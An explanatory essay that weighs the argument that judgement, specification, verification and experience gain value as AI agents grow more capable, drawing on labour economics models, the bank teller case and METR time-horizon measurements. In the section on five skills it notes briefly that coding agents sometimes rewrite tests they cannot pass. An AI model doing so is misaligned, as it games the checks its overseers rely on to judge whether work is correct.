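# Which human skills gain value as AI agents grow more capable, and how sound the argument for them is

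## What is the argument, and which skills is it about?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with little or no human help. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent given a faulty program can search the code, change it, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. As agents have become able to finish longer tasks, many economists, engineers and career writers have argued that this will make some human skills more valuable, chiefly judgement, experience and the ability to say exactly what one wants.

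Most of the evidence comes from software, where daily work has changed most. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), which reviews the programming question-and-answer site's yearly surveys, reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023. Many of those tools proposed the next line or two of code as the programmer typed, and the programmer pressed Tab to accept. In March 2025, 2.5 times as many users of Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, still relied on tab completion as on agents. A year later, twice as many used agents as tab completion, and agents running on remote servers wrote 35% of the changes that Cursor's own engineers merged, according to InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026). These figures come from Cursor, which sells agents, but Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) also found growing use: 37%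 of respondents used agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025.

The tasks people hand to agents have also changed. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, gives the instructions for a small example. The agent must read one numbered entry in a project's list of bugs and requests, build only what it describes, and leave sign-in, billing and the existing tests alone. It must then run three sets of checks, stop and explain if any of them cannot run, and submit a draft of the change with a note of the remaining risks and any decisions left for a person. A person then accepts or rejects the change.

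That person may not read much of the code. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdraws his advice from two years earlier to review every generated line, though he still wants a person to be responsible for each decision to ship. Working with agents is also less smooth than this suggests. In *Meet the new Cursor*, Cursor's founders, Truell and Asif, describe engineers who still micromanage individual agents and juggle several conversations with them at once.

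### The argument, step by step

Writers usually state the argument in a sentence or two. For instance, Gilman (2026), in *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, expects the cost of producing content to fall towards zero and the rewards to go to people who can find what matters in a mass of output and get others to act on it. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion, each of which can be tested in a different way.

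1. Agents do more and more of the execution, meaning the work of carrying out a task once somebody has decided what the task is. The usual evidence is the time horizon: the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs for it, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. What do such measurements show, and what do they leave out?
2. The tasks that remain are complements to execution. A complement is an input that becomes more valuable when another input becomes cheaper or more plentiful. This is a matter for economics: when does automating part of a job raise the value of the rest?
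3. People do the remaining tasks better than AI does, or more cheaply. Here the questions multiply. Will telling an agent what one wants stay a human task? Do AI models lag people in judgement? Can people check what agents produce, and does a person, especially an experienced one, improve it?
4. Few people can do those tasks, and others cannot quickly learn to. That depends on how people gain judgement in the first place, which is awkward if agents now do the work on which beginners used to practise.
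5. So the work of the people who can do them gains value. If that is right, jobs and pay should begin to show it. A separate question is how long the advantage could last while AI keeps improving.

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so it is less likely to be sound than any one premise is to be true. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and the four were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be only about 41%. The skills might still gain value for some other reason, and each premise can be true of one skill and false of another.

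### Todd's list

Todd (2025) gives a careful popular version of the argument in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*. The careers advice charity 80,000 Hours has the same text on its site under the title *How not to lose your job to AI*. Todd's historical model is the cash machine, which did not reduce the number of bank tellers for two decades. He expects wages in general to rise before they fall. He looks for skills that are hard for AI, that firms need in order to deploy AI, that produce things the world could use far more of, and that other people find hard to learn, and he lists six groups of them. Several of his reasons rely on the idea of a bottleneck, the step that limits total output once the other steps have become fast or cheap.

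| Skills | Todd's reason for expecting a gain |
|---|---|
| Using AI to solve real problems | Better AI gives more power to whoever directs it, and the messy parts it cannot do become bottlenecks |
| Personal effectiveness: productivity, social skills, fast learning | These help in every job and multiply a person's other skills |
| Leadership: management, strategy, entrepreneurship, true expertise | When getting things done is easier, deciding what to do matters more |
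| Communications and taste | When content is plentiful, selecting the good and keeping an audience's trust matter more |
| Getting things done in government | Citizens want real people to make decisions, and governments adopt AI slowly |
| Complex physical skills | Robots lag behind software, above all in unpredictable places |

Todd is less sure about coding, applied mathematics, routine office work, visual creation and the more predictable manual jobs such as driving.

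His test about demand makes explicit an assumption in the numbered steps, that people buy more of a service when it gets cheaper. If AI halves the cost of preparing a tax return, people still file one return a year and keep the savings, so demand for the remaining human work doesn't grow. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent, which is close to zero for tax returns.

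Todd argues that leadership and research taste are hard for AI because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a grade, and shifts towards whatever earned the better grade. That works well when a program can score the result quickly and easily, for example by running tests. Building a company offers no such score for years, and nobody has recorded every step that founders take. In June 2025, Todd put AI's limit for software work at tasks of about an hour. Agents have since gone far past that limit, so his argument now depends more on the explanation than on that example. He allowed for this, and thought it possible that AI would overtake most people at long, messy tasks relatively soon.

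The list also mixes skills that AI lacks with work that people would rather have humans do. The government entry rests partly on that preference, but price affects whether people act on such preferences. Todd gives the example of weddings, where most couples would like live musicians but most play a recording because it costs so much less.

### Five skills in one software project

Engineers make a narrower version of the argument, about their own trade. Paxton (2026), in *What Remains of Software Engineering*, divides the work into taste (determining what is good), judgement (deciding which problems are worth solving and how to formulate them) and execution. He expects coding agents to take over execution completely, to need help with judgement and to struggle with taste, and he thinks taste and judgement become more valuable as execution gets cheaper. Osmani presents the same idea in *Software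 Factories, Light and Dark*, describing a production line on which writing code, testing it and scanning it for security holes cost almost nothing and review is the one expensive step. Both men write from daily practice, which gives their accounts some weight, but they describe where an engineer's attention goes. They do not establish that employers pay more for that attention, and engineers have an obvious interest in believing that employers do.

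Five terms cover the skills these writers have in mind, and a small project can show how they differ. Suppose a team that runs a web app for film fans wants an agent to add a way to mark favourites.

Somebody first has to decide whether favourites are worth adding before a better search page or a dark theme, and whether they are worth maintaining. This takes *goal-setting judgement*, the skill of deciding what is worth doing and how to weigh the possible outcomes. Osmani needs it whenever he considers letting agents finish his abandoned projects, because a project with even five users may require years of maintenance.

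The *specification* comes next. It tells the agent what a person wants, what constraints apply, and how success will be judged. For the film app, it might require that a user's favourites still be there after signing out and back in, and that the agent leave billing alone. Gaps in the specification cause serious problems. Osmani imagines asking an agent to add a new sign-in option to a page with room for only three. The agent makes room by removing an old option that customers wanted.

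*Verification* means establishing that finished work is correct and does what the person wanted. Tests are part of this, but an agent that cannot pass a test will sometimes rewrite it, so someone has to check that the tests still measure the right thing. *Evaluative judgement*, often called taste, is the ability to tell good work from bad, including when no test or quick feedback can show which it is. Osmani once merged a favourites feature after its tests passed and it seemed fine in the browser. Days later he wanted to change it because tapping the icon did not produce quite the right effect.

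He then opened the code and found that he could not explain how it worked, although the project was his and he had approved the change. *Experience* is knowledge gained by doing the work, and it covers both a craft in general and a particular codebase, firm or client. Osmani had plenty of general experience, but he lacked experience with this code because the agent had done the work.

The border between taste and verification moves. *The role of engineers in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes an example. Cate, an engineer, noticed a menu button floating in the middle of the page on her phone. Her team's automated tests compared pictures of each page, but only at desktop width. She switched on pictures at phone width, found nine smaller faults by eye, such as squeezed buttons and labels overlapping names, and then began building a detector that measures every page component for elements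 that overlap or spill out of their containers. She thinks the engineer's job is to fix the system that let the faulty part through, and the incident supports her, but once the detector works, spotting that kind of fault no longer takes a trained eye.

### Two things called "judgement"

Paxton and Osmani both praise judgment, but they mean different skills. Paxton means choosing problems, while Osmani uses the word for reviewing finished work, which is one step on his production line.

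*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) identifies this confusion in the wider literature. One meaning of judgement is preference-setting, which is specifying goals and what each outcome is worth. This matches goal-setting judgement and is what economists normally mean. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), for example, defines judgement as the process of determining payoffs. The other meaning is verification competence, the skill of evaluating output, which covers both verification and evaluative judgement. Margondai and colleagues argue that handing work to AI does not obviously weaken a person's ability to know what to want, but that the ability to evaluate output probably fades without practice. If so, an economic model in which preference-setting gains value is not evidence that reviewing skills will gain value, and an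 experiment in which people review badly is not evidence against the value of goal-setting.

Even goal-setting judgement has parts that behave differently. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, separate opportunity judgement, the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve something, from payoff judgement, the ability to know which action suits a given situation, as when a physician knows what treatment should follow a diagnosis. In their simplest model a worker improves a product round by round. In each round she spots a further improvement with probability γ, each improvement brings a net benefit M, and the process ends when she fails to spot one. The expected total is

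γM / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.5 the total is M, and with γ at 0.9 it is 9M. If a tool adds 10 to the value of each improvement, the worker with the lower γ gains 10 and the worker with the higher γ gains 90, so the tool complements an eye for improvements. In the model this holds for every such tool. It is less certain that tools complement payoff judgement, because people put in less effort when a tool helps them, and a large enough drop in effort can cancel the gain. The tool also substitutes for skill in implementation, so that skill loses value.

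However, the arithmetic holds γ fixed, so the tool makes improvements more valuable but doesn't help anyone find them. That fits the paper's example of computer-aided design. An agent that proposed good improvements itself would also raise the weaker worker's γ, and if it brought both workers to 0.9, the difference between them would disappear. The complementarity in the model therefore depends on the assumption that people still do the remaining task better than the agent.

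### Three things called "gaining value"

Saying that a skill gains value can mean that people who have it earn more, that they produce more per hour, or that the skill rises in rank among other skills. Often one of these happens without the others.

Output per hour can rise without pay rising. Margondai and colleagues cite payroll-linked data on 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces. After two years, AI chatbots had saved a modest amount of time but had no significant effect on earnings in any of eleven exposed occupations. An employer and an employee could fairly disagree about whether the tools had made an hour of this work more valuable, since the employer may judge by output and the employee by pay.

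Pay can also rise without rising relative to other people's. Todd's example is a maker of bespoke Neapolitan suits, whose craft is hard for AI to copy but not needed by AI. He expects the market value of that skill to grow roughly in line with global income. He predicts much the same for a server in a fancy restaurant, whose pay could rise without any increase in plates carried per hour. Many people could learn that job fairly quickly, so newcomers would keep wages from rising faster. The tailor is an awkward case for Todd's method, which requires a skill to meet at least two of his four tests. Bespoke tailoring meets two, since it is hard for AI and presumably hard to learn, yet he does not expect its value to outpace global income.

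A skill can even gain value relative to other skills while the people who have it earn less. Suppose that over five years the pay for writing code falls by 40% and the pay for reviewing it falls by 10%. A student choosing between the two would be right to choose reviewing, even though reviewers would earn less than they did before.

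## When does automating part of a job raise the value of the rest?

The premise that the remaining tasks complement execution is older than AI agents. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor's 2015 version: "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it". Autor had in mind a chain of production in which one failed step ruins the whole product. Making some steps in such a chain cheaper, faster or more reliable raises the value of the steps that people still do.

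That is a claim about the value of a task. What people earn for doing the task also depends on how many others could do it and on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

### A ten-hour project

Suppose that a software project takes 10 hours of human work, 8 of execution and 2 of judgement. Customers pay for whole projects, so execution and judgement are complements, and neither is useful without the other. Agents then cut the human time spent on execution to 0.8 hours. The project now takes 2.8 hours of human work, so the remaining share of the original hours is s = 0.28.

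Judgement is now the bottleneck, taking up 71% of the working time, up from 20%. Even if agents cut the human time spent on execution to zero, the project would still take 2 hours. Halving the time spent on judgement would save more than eliminating the remaining execution time.

Each worker can now complete about 3.6 times as many projects, and the effect on the wage depends on how far the price must fall before customers buy them all. Assume that the agents cost nothing, that competition keeps the price of a project equal to its labour cost, and that the same people work the same hours. If the elasticity of demand, e, is 2, the price has to fall to 53% of its old level, and each worker earns about 1.9 times as much as before. If e is 0.5, the price has to fall to 8% of its old level, and each worker earns 0.28 times the old wage. If e is 1, the wage stays the same.

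The general formula follows from the same assumptions. With a wage w and h hours per project, the price is wh, and customers buy A(wh)^(−e) projects, where A stands for the size of the market. Multiplying by h gives the hours of work that firms need. Setting those hours equal to the fixed supply of labour, L, gives

w = (A/L)^(1/e) × h^((1 − e)/e).

When the hours per project fall from h to sh, the new wage divided by the old is therefore

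s^((1 − e)/e).

If people can instead enter and leave the trade freely, the wage stays the same and the number of jobs changes by a factor of s^(1 − e). Imas gives an extreme case in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Ten workers each make one calculator a day until new technology lets each of them make ten. The firm dismisses nine workers if customers want no more calculators than before, but hires more if cheaper calculators attract enough new buyers.

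Most labour markets lie somewhere between a fixed supply of workers and free entry, so both pay and the number of jobs change. Real agents also cost money, so the price of a project falls less than it does here. If AI can supply the judgement too, the price of AI judgement caps the wage.

### How many people can do what remains

The example has so far let everyone who worked on the old project work on the new one. But somebody who was good at the 8 hours of execution may be poor at the 2 hours of judgement. Let only a fraction f of the workers be able to do what remains. The supply of labour falls from L to fL, and the ratio of the new wage to the old becomes

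(s^(1 − e) / f)^(1/e).

With e = 1 and f = 0.5, the ratio is 2. Customers spend the same total on projects as before, but half as many people share it, and the rest lose this work.

| Elasticity of demand | New wage ÷ old, if everyone can do the rest | New wage ÷ old, if half can | Jobs ÷ old jobs, if everyone can and the wage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
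| 2 | 1.89 | 2.67 | 3.57 |

In every cell of this table, the project needs the same two hours of judgement and is worthless without them. Yet the wage of the person who supplies them ranges from about a quarter of its old level to more than two and a half times it. Scarcity and demand determine that wage, so it isn't enough to argue that judgement will pay more because nothing can happen without it.

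Under the formula, the wage rises only if f is smaller than s^(1 − e). This always holds when e is above 1. When e is 0.5, it holds only if fewer than about 53% of the workers can do the remaining tasks. In a saturated market, a skill therefore has to be fairly rare for its wage to rise.

f is not fixed either, because a high wage gives people a reason to learn. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation across the whole economy, has the same feature. Tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back total output, but less so when workers can move into them quickly. In the model, a planner can immediately move all human labour onto the remaining tasks, which is nearly the opposite of a world where good judgement takes ten years to acquire.

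### When the quality of each task multiplies

In the ten-hour project, people used the time they saved to take on more projects. They could instead have spent it doing the remaining work better. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* models this possibility. The name comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer about production where one bad part spoils everything. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 by a faulty rubber seal called an O-ring.

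In the model a job consists of n tasks, and the value of the output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. A worker has h hours. The quality of a task is a times the hours spent on it, so a worker who divides the time evenly produces

(ah/n)^n.

A firm then automates k of the tasks with machines of quality θ. The worker spreads the same h hours over the n − k tasks that are left, and output becomes

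θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k).

Gans and Goldfarb call the gain from this concentration of effort the focus mechanism. Because of it, output can rise even if the machine does its tasks worse than the person did. Rearranging the two expressions gives the machine quality at which output breaks even. If one of five tasks is automated, the worker has 25% more time for each of the other four, and the machine needs to reach only 41% of the person's old quality. If nine of ten tasks are automated, the machine has to reach 77% on each of the nine.

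That last case resembles one described by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks under what conditions this would happen. A lawyer who no longer reads routine documents may spend the day testing a client's strategy, and the service may improve enough to bring in new clients. Or there may be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it.

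The model assumes that spending ten times as many hours on the remaining 10% makes the result ten times as good, but few decisions improve that much with longer thought. If quality grows only with the square root of time, the machine in the ten-task case must reach 88% of the person's quality instead of 77%. The focus mechanism still works, but it compensates for less of the machine's lower quality. It also raises the value of what one worker produces, so demand matters here too, because someone must want the better service or more of it.

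Multiplication also makes automation harder to forecast, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Firms may therefore adopt tools in bundles, with long pauses between them. Imas adds that a firm's incentive to automate a task depends on how many tasks are left. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate one. If nineteen other tasks still need a person, the firm spends the money and still has to pay the worker, but if this is the last task, it saves the whole wage. On this reasoning, a long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly driving, is in more danger than a management consultant with seven or eight distinct tasks, even though AI can already help with more of the consultant's work. A reader commenting on Imas's essay pointed out that workers in such jobs become more and more valuable, then rather suddenly stop being valuable.

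### Whether the hard or the easy tasks go

The worked example took the fraction f as given. Autor and Thompson (2025) explain in *Expertise* where it might come from. They rank tasks by the expertise required and assume that a worker can do any task at or below her own level and none above it. They also assume that each worker in an occupation must do all of its tasks that aren't automated, so the hardest of those tasks determines who can enter. If automation removes easier tasks, the same people qualify, they spend more of their time on hard work, and their wages rise. If automation removes the hardest task, less expert people can enter and wages fall.

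In the formal version, automation starts with the lowest-ranked tasks and moves up. An occupation's wage rises while machines take over the simpler parts of the job, because this makes the worker more productive. When automation reaches the occupation's hardest task, the wage drops at once to the level paid for work that anyone can do, and employment jumps as new workers enter the occupation.

Computers took over much of the routine work of both bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks. For bookkeepers this was the easier part of the job, and problem-solving remained. Stock clerks lost the harder part, such as checking goods against specifications, and were left largely with counting, weighing and shelving. Between 1980 and 2018 the number of American bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an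 hour. The number of stock clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Multiplying the number of bookkeepers by their hourly wage allows a comparison with the ten-hour project, though only a rough one, since the whole economy grew in those years. The total fell by only about 5%, so a group almost a third smaller divided nearly the same sum, much as in the case where e is 1 and few people can do the rest. Autor and Thompson concede that the number of bookkeepers may instead have fallen because firms needed only so much bookkeeping. Their model excludes that explanation by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1. They chose this assumption to show that experts can lose even when demand is favorable to them, but it means that the model doesn't cover the top row of the table. They report the same pattern of wages and jobs across 303 occupations.

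Under this framework, the effect of AI agents on a job depends on whether execution was the hard part or the easy part. Many programmers spent years learning to write code that works. If that skill was what kept other people out, and plenty of people can describe an app and notice when it doesn't work properly, then programmers are like the stock clerks. If the scarce skill was knowing what to build and how systems fail, they are like the bookkeepers. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, stress that the same technology can raise the barrier to some occupations while lowering it for others.

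Autor and Thompson's model fits AI least well in assuming that automation moves from easy tasks to hard ones. An agent can write a difficult sorting routine and then put a button in the wrong place. They note that their general structure allows automation in any order, so this doesn't refute them, but nobody can predict what will happen to an occupation from how far AI has moved up the ranking of its tasks by difficulty.

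### Judgement that loses value

Both of these models are about tasks in general, while Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have spent several years studying judgement in particular. *Exploring the impact of artificial intelligence* (2019) treats AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Better prediction lets people take riskier decisions, and the paper's central result is that this raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers the return to others.

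A bank that can barely tell good borrowers from bad refuses most small firms, so a loan officer who can spot the promising exceptions is worth a lot. Once the bank can predict defaults better, it lends to more firms, and that officer has fewer good borrowers to rescue from among the refusals. A colleague who can detect hidden trouble in applications the software approved has more to do than before, even though both officers exercise judgement and both may be excellent at it.

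But the same paper shows that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would improve them. Judgement takes time and effort, which can outweigh the benefit of a slightly better decision.

In the later paper on "bicycles for the mind", Agrawal and colleagues ask what better tools do to inequality. Their answer changes as the tools improve. In one version of the model, a worker's output is worth

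Γ × (Bs + θ/s),

where s is now the worker's skill at implementation, θ is the quality of the tool, B sums up the worker's ability to choose the right action and the value of a success, and Γ grows with the worker's eye for improvements. The tool's contribution is divided by s, so it helps unskilled implementers most. Take two workers with the same eye for improvements, one of them twice as skilled at implementation, who produce 100 and 50 without a tool. A tool that adds 20 to the first adds 40 to the second, and the gap between them shrinks from 50 to 30. Between workers who differ only in their eye for improvements, the gap still grows, as it does in the simplest version of the model.

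If workers' skill varies enough relative to their judgement, inequality first falls and then rises as the tool improves. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that studies in which AI narrows the gap between workers may have captured only the early stage, when inequality is falling. That is possible, but the conclusion relies on dividing by s, which comes from a particular choice of equations and could be challenged. Agrawal and colleagues also mention an experiment in which the economist Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to randomly chosen students in a university debating competition. The weaker debaters became clearer, while the stronger ones gained in credibility, rhetoric and refutation, which look more like judgement.

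To automate a process fully, someone has to specify all the judgement in advance. If better tools make human judgement during the process more productive, a firm may find full automation less attractive as the tools improve. This argument depends on the tools leaving the judgement to people.

### Where the models disagree

The example of the team that wants to add favourites to its film app shows most clearly how the models differ. In the O-ring model, the person who decides on the feature and reviews it gains if the agents' code is good enough, because she can give those tasks her full attention. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, she gains if she is good at seeing what to improve next, but her coding skill loses value. In Autor and Thompson's model, whether she gains depends on who else could now do her job, and she loses if deciding and reviewing are easier than coding was.

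The O-ring and expertise models differ partly in what they hold fixed. The O-ring model assumes a given worker whose time is scarce, while the expertise model assumes that many others could enter her occupation. A good AI agent could therefore help her produce more, as Gans and Goldfarb expect, while also letting in so many competitors that she earns less.

All three also take the list of tasks more or less as given, and other economists object to this. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and lets AI run several neighbouring steps as one chain. The usual rule, that people keep the steps at which they have the advantage, can then fail, so being better at a step in the middle of a chain gives a worker little protection. For example, a designer might choose better wording for the favourites button than the agent does,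 but if the agent has to stop, hand over and wait before it can run the tests, the team may let it choose the wording as well.

Firms can also change which tasks make up a job. Gans describes a hospital where a radiologist read images and talked to physicians while a technical specialist handled quality control. When AI reads the images, the hospital can combine consultation and oversight of the AI in one broad role, which rewards people who are decent at both, or split them between two specialists, which rewards people who are very good at one. Autor and Thompson's barrier to entry, the hardest task that every worker must do, depends on that choice.

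Whether two tasks are complements may depend on what firms know about their workers as well as on the technology. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), workers know which tasks they like and the firm does not. If the firm is missing only a little information about these preferences, automating one task makes the others cheaper for the firm and leaves workers worse off. If it is missing much more, automation can make the remaining tasks more expensive for the firm and leave workers better off.

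### Cash machines and bank clerks

The standard historical example is the bank teller, which the economist James Bessen made well known. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), he argued that new technology was moving workers into different jobs more than it was eliminating jobs. Bessen pieced together figures on cash machines and tellers from scattered sources. According to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), they show that the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly as the machines spread.

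The mechanism is the same as in the ten-hour project. A branch needed fewer tellers (13 instead of 21, by Todd's figures), so it cost less to run, and banks opened more branches. The remaining tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers.

The bank teller case is a little weaker than its reputation. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 21, banks needed about 62% more branches just to employ the same number of tellers. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but some of the growth in branches, and so in demand for tellers, came from deregulation, which in the same period let banks open branches where the law had previously stopped them.

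The story is also about jobs, though people often retell it as if it were about pay. Talking to customers became a larger part of the work, but many people can do that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* lists a high school diploma and short on-the-job training as the usual requirements, and puts median pay in May 2025 at $43,030 a year, compared with $50,980 for all occupations. In the formula, f was close to 1.

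Then the number of tellers fell. In 2018, Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* reported 472,000 tellers, over 10% more than in 2000, and 18% more branches in 2017 than in 2000. Branches had survived even though customers could already pay in cheques and move money by phone. By 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that the number of tellers has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010 and that job advertisements for them have fallen by almost two-thirds. If these counts are comparable, most of the decline came after 2018, when the reassuring account of automation's effect on tellers was already well established.

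Cash machines had automated one task inside the branch, but people still did their banking there. Online banking let customers do without the branch, and so without the conversation at the counter that was supposed to be the teller's lasting advantage. The wage formula cannot capture this through s or e, because it holds the size of the market, A, constant. Here A shrank because customers had found a substitute for the whole service, even though tellers were no worse at dealing with them than in 2000.

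The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects another 13% of teller jobs to disappear by 2035, as branches close and newer cash machines take on tasks such as issuing cards and spotting forged notes. It also expects these machines to leave tellers with only the most complex customer service, which it gives as a reason banks will need fewer tellers.

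## What do measurements of task length show, and what do they leave out?

The argument's first premise is that agents do more and more of the execution. The main evidence for this is a measure called the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced in March 2025. People constantly repost METR's chart of it, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that they often mean to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

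### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster takes 8 hours. A program scores every task.

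The researchers hired skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and timed them on most of the tasks. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For tasks without usable times, they used estimates.

AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. Success became rarer as the human time went up, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the decline for each agent. The curve can be written as

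P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted to the agent's results. When t equals h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls with length. With h at 60 minutes and β at 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

A horizon is therefore a level of difficulty, expressed in human time. People often misread it as the length of time an agent can work unattended, a mistake that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects in its list of common questions. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and look fewer things up. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since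 many people could divide them up.

Task length is a separate measurement from how long agents actually run. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped. Only the longest 0.1% of these stretches exceeded 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic's best public model at the time had a 50% horizon of about five hours.

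### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026 and estimated the trend again. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They used new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

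| Published | Tasks | Models covered | Horizon doubles about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months |
| January 2026 | 228 | since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| January 2026 | 228 | since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | new, harder set | up to November 2026 | 3.6 months |

The rows differ in their tasks as well as their dates, so the fall in doubling time from 6.8 months to 3.6 isn't entirely due to acceleration. For models since 2023, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the enlarged set gave 131, although the models were mostly the same. The revision also raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. Some of the acceleration is real, though, because the old tasks also gave a shorter doubling time, 109 days, for models since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear speed-up in several other measures, around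 when developers released reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Comparing levels across versions is even harder. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered her forecasts much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown from 12 hours to about 68 in nine months. The best figure in November was 27 hours, close to her January forecast.

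The most likely explanation is that the 12-hour figure was imprecise and that the tasks then changed. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models could do all but a few of the tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is why the November set needed longer tasks.

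### From a 50% chance to something one can rely on

Someone who hands work to an agent usually wants better odds than one in two. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of what happens at higher standards, in which the agent runs a constant risk of failure for each unit of task length. Success then decays as radioactive atoms do:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Setting the probability to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, and 0.99 gives t = 0.0145h. A horizon of 27 hours at 50% becomes 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%.

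METR's own estimates drop faster than this. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours. In the logistic formula, a factor of four gives a β of 1, and a factor of six gives a β of about 0.77. If the same curves held up to 99%, the horizon there would be between 4 and 16 minutes.

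But the figure at 99% is guesswork under either formula. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's two lead authors, later wrote a list of the method's limits for METR. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

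Even the 80% figure is a less direct measurement than it seems, because METR reads it off the curve it fitted for the 50% horizon. That curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude.

A 50% success rate across tasks also does not mean an even chance of success on each one. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. If each attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. So the steady decline in Ord's model may describe the average well even though failures are concentrated in particular tasks, and retrying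 a failed task will often not help.

People who delegate benefit from knowing in advance which tasks an agent can do. Suppose a manager has nine jobs of about two hours each, and GPT-5 always succeeds at three, always fails at three and sometimes succeeds at the rest. If she can tell which are which, she can delegate the three it always completes and hardly check them. Otherwise she has to check all nine, even though the agent and its time horizon are the same.

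Kwa's list includes two more warnings about reading the horizon as a measure of how much work people can hand over. Some work needs a success rate above 98% before it is worth automating, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

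### How much the estimates depend on the method

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to the relation between human time and difficulty for AI. The spline predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's straight-line assumption did.

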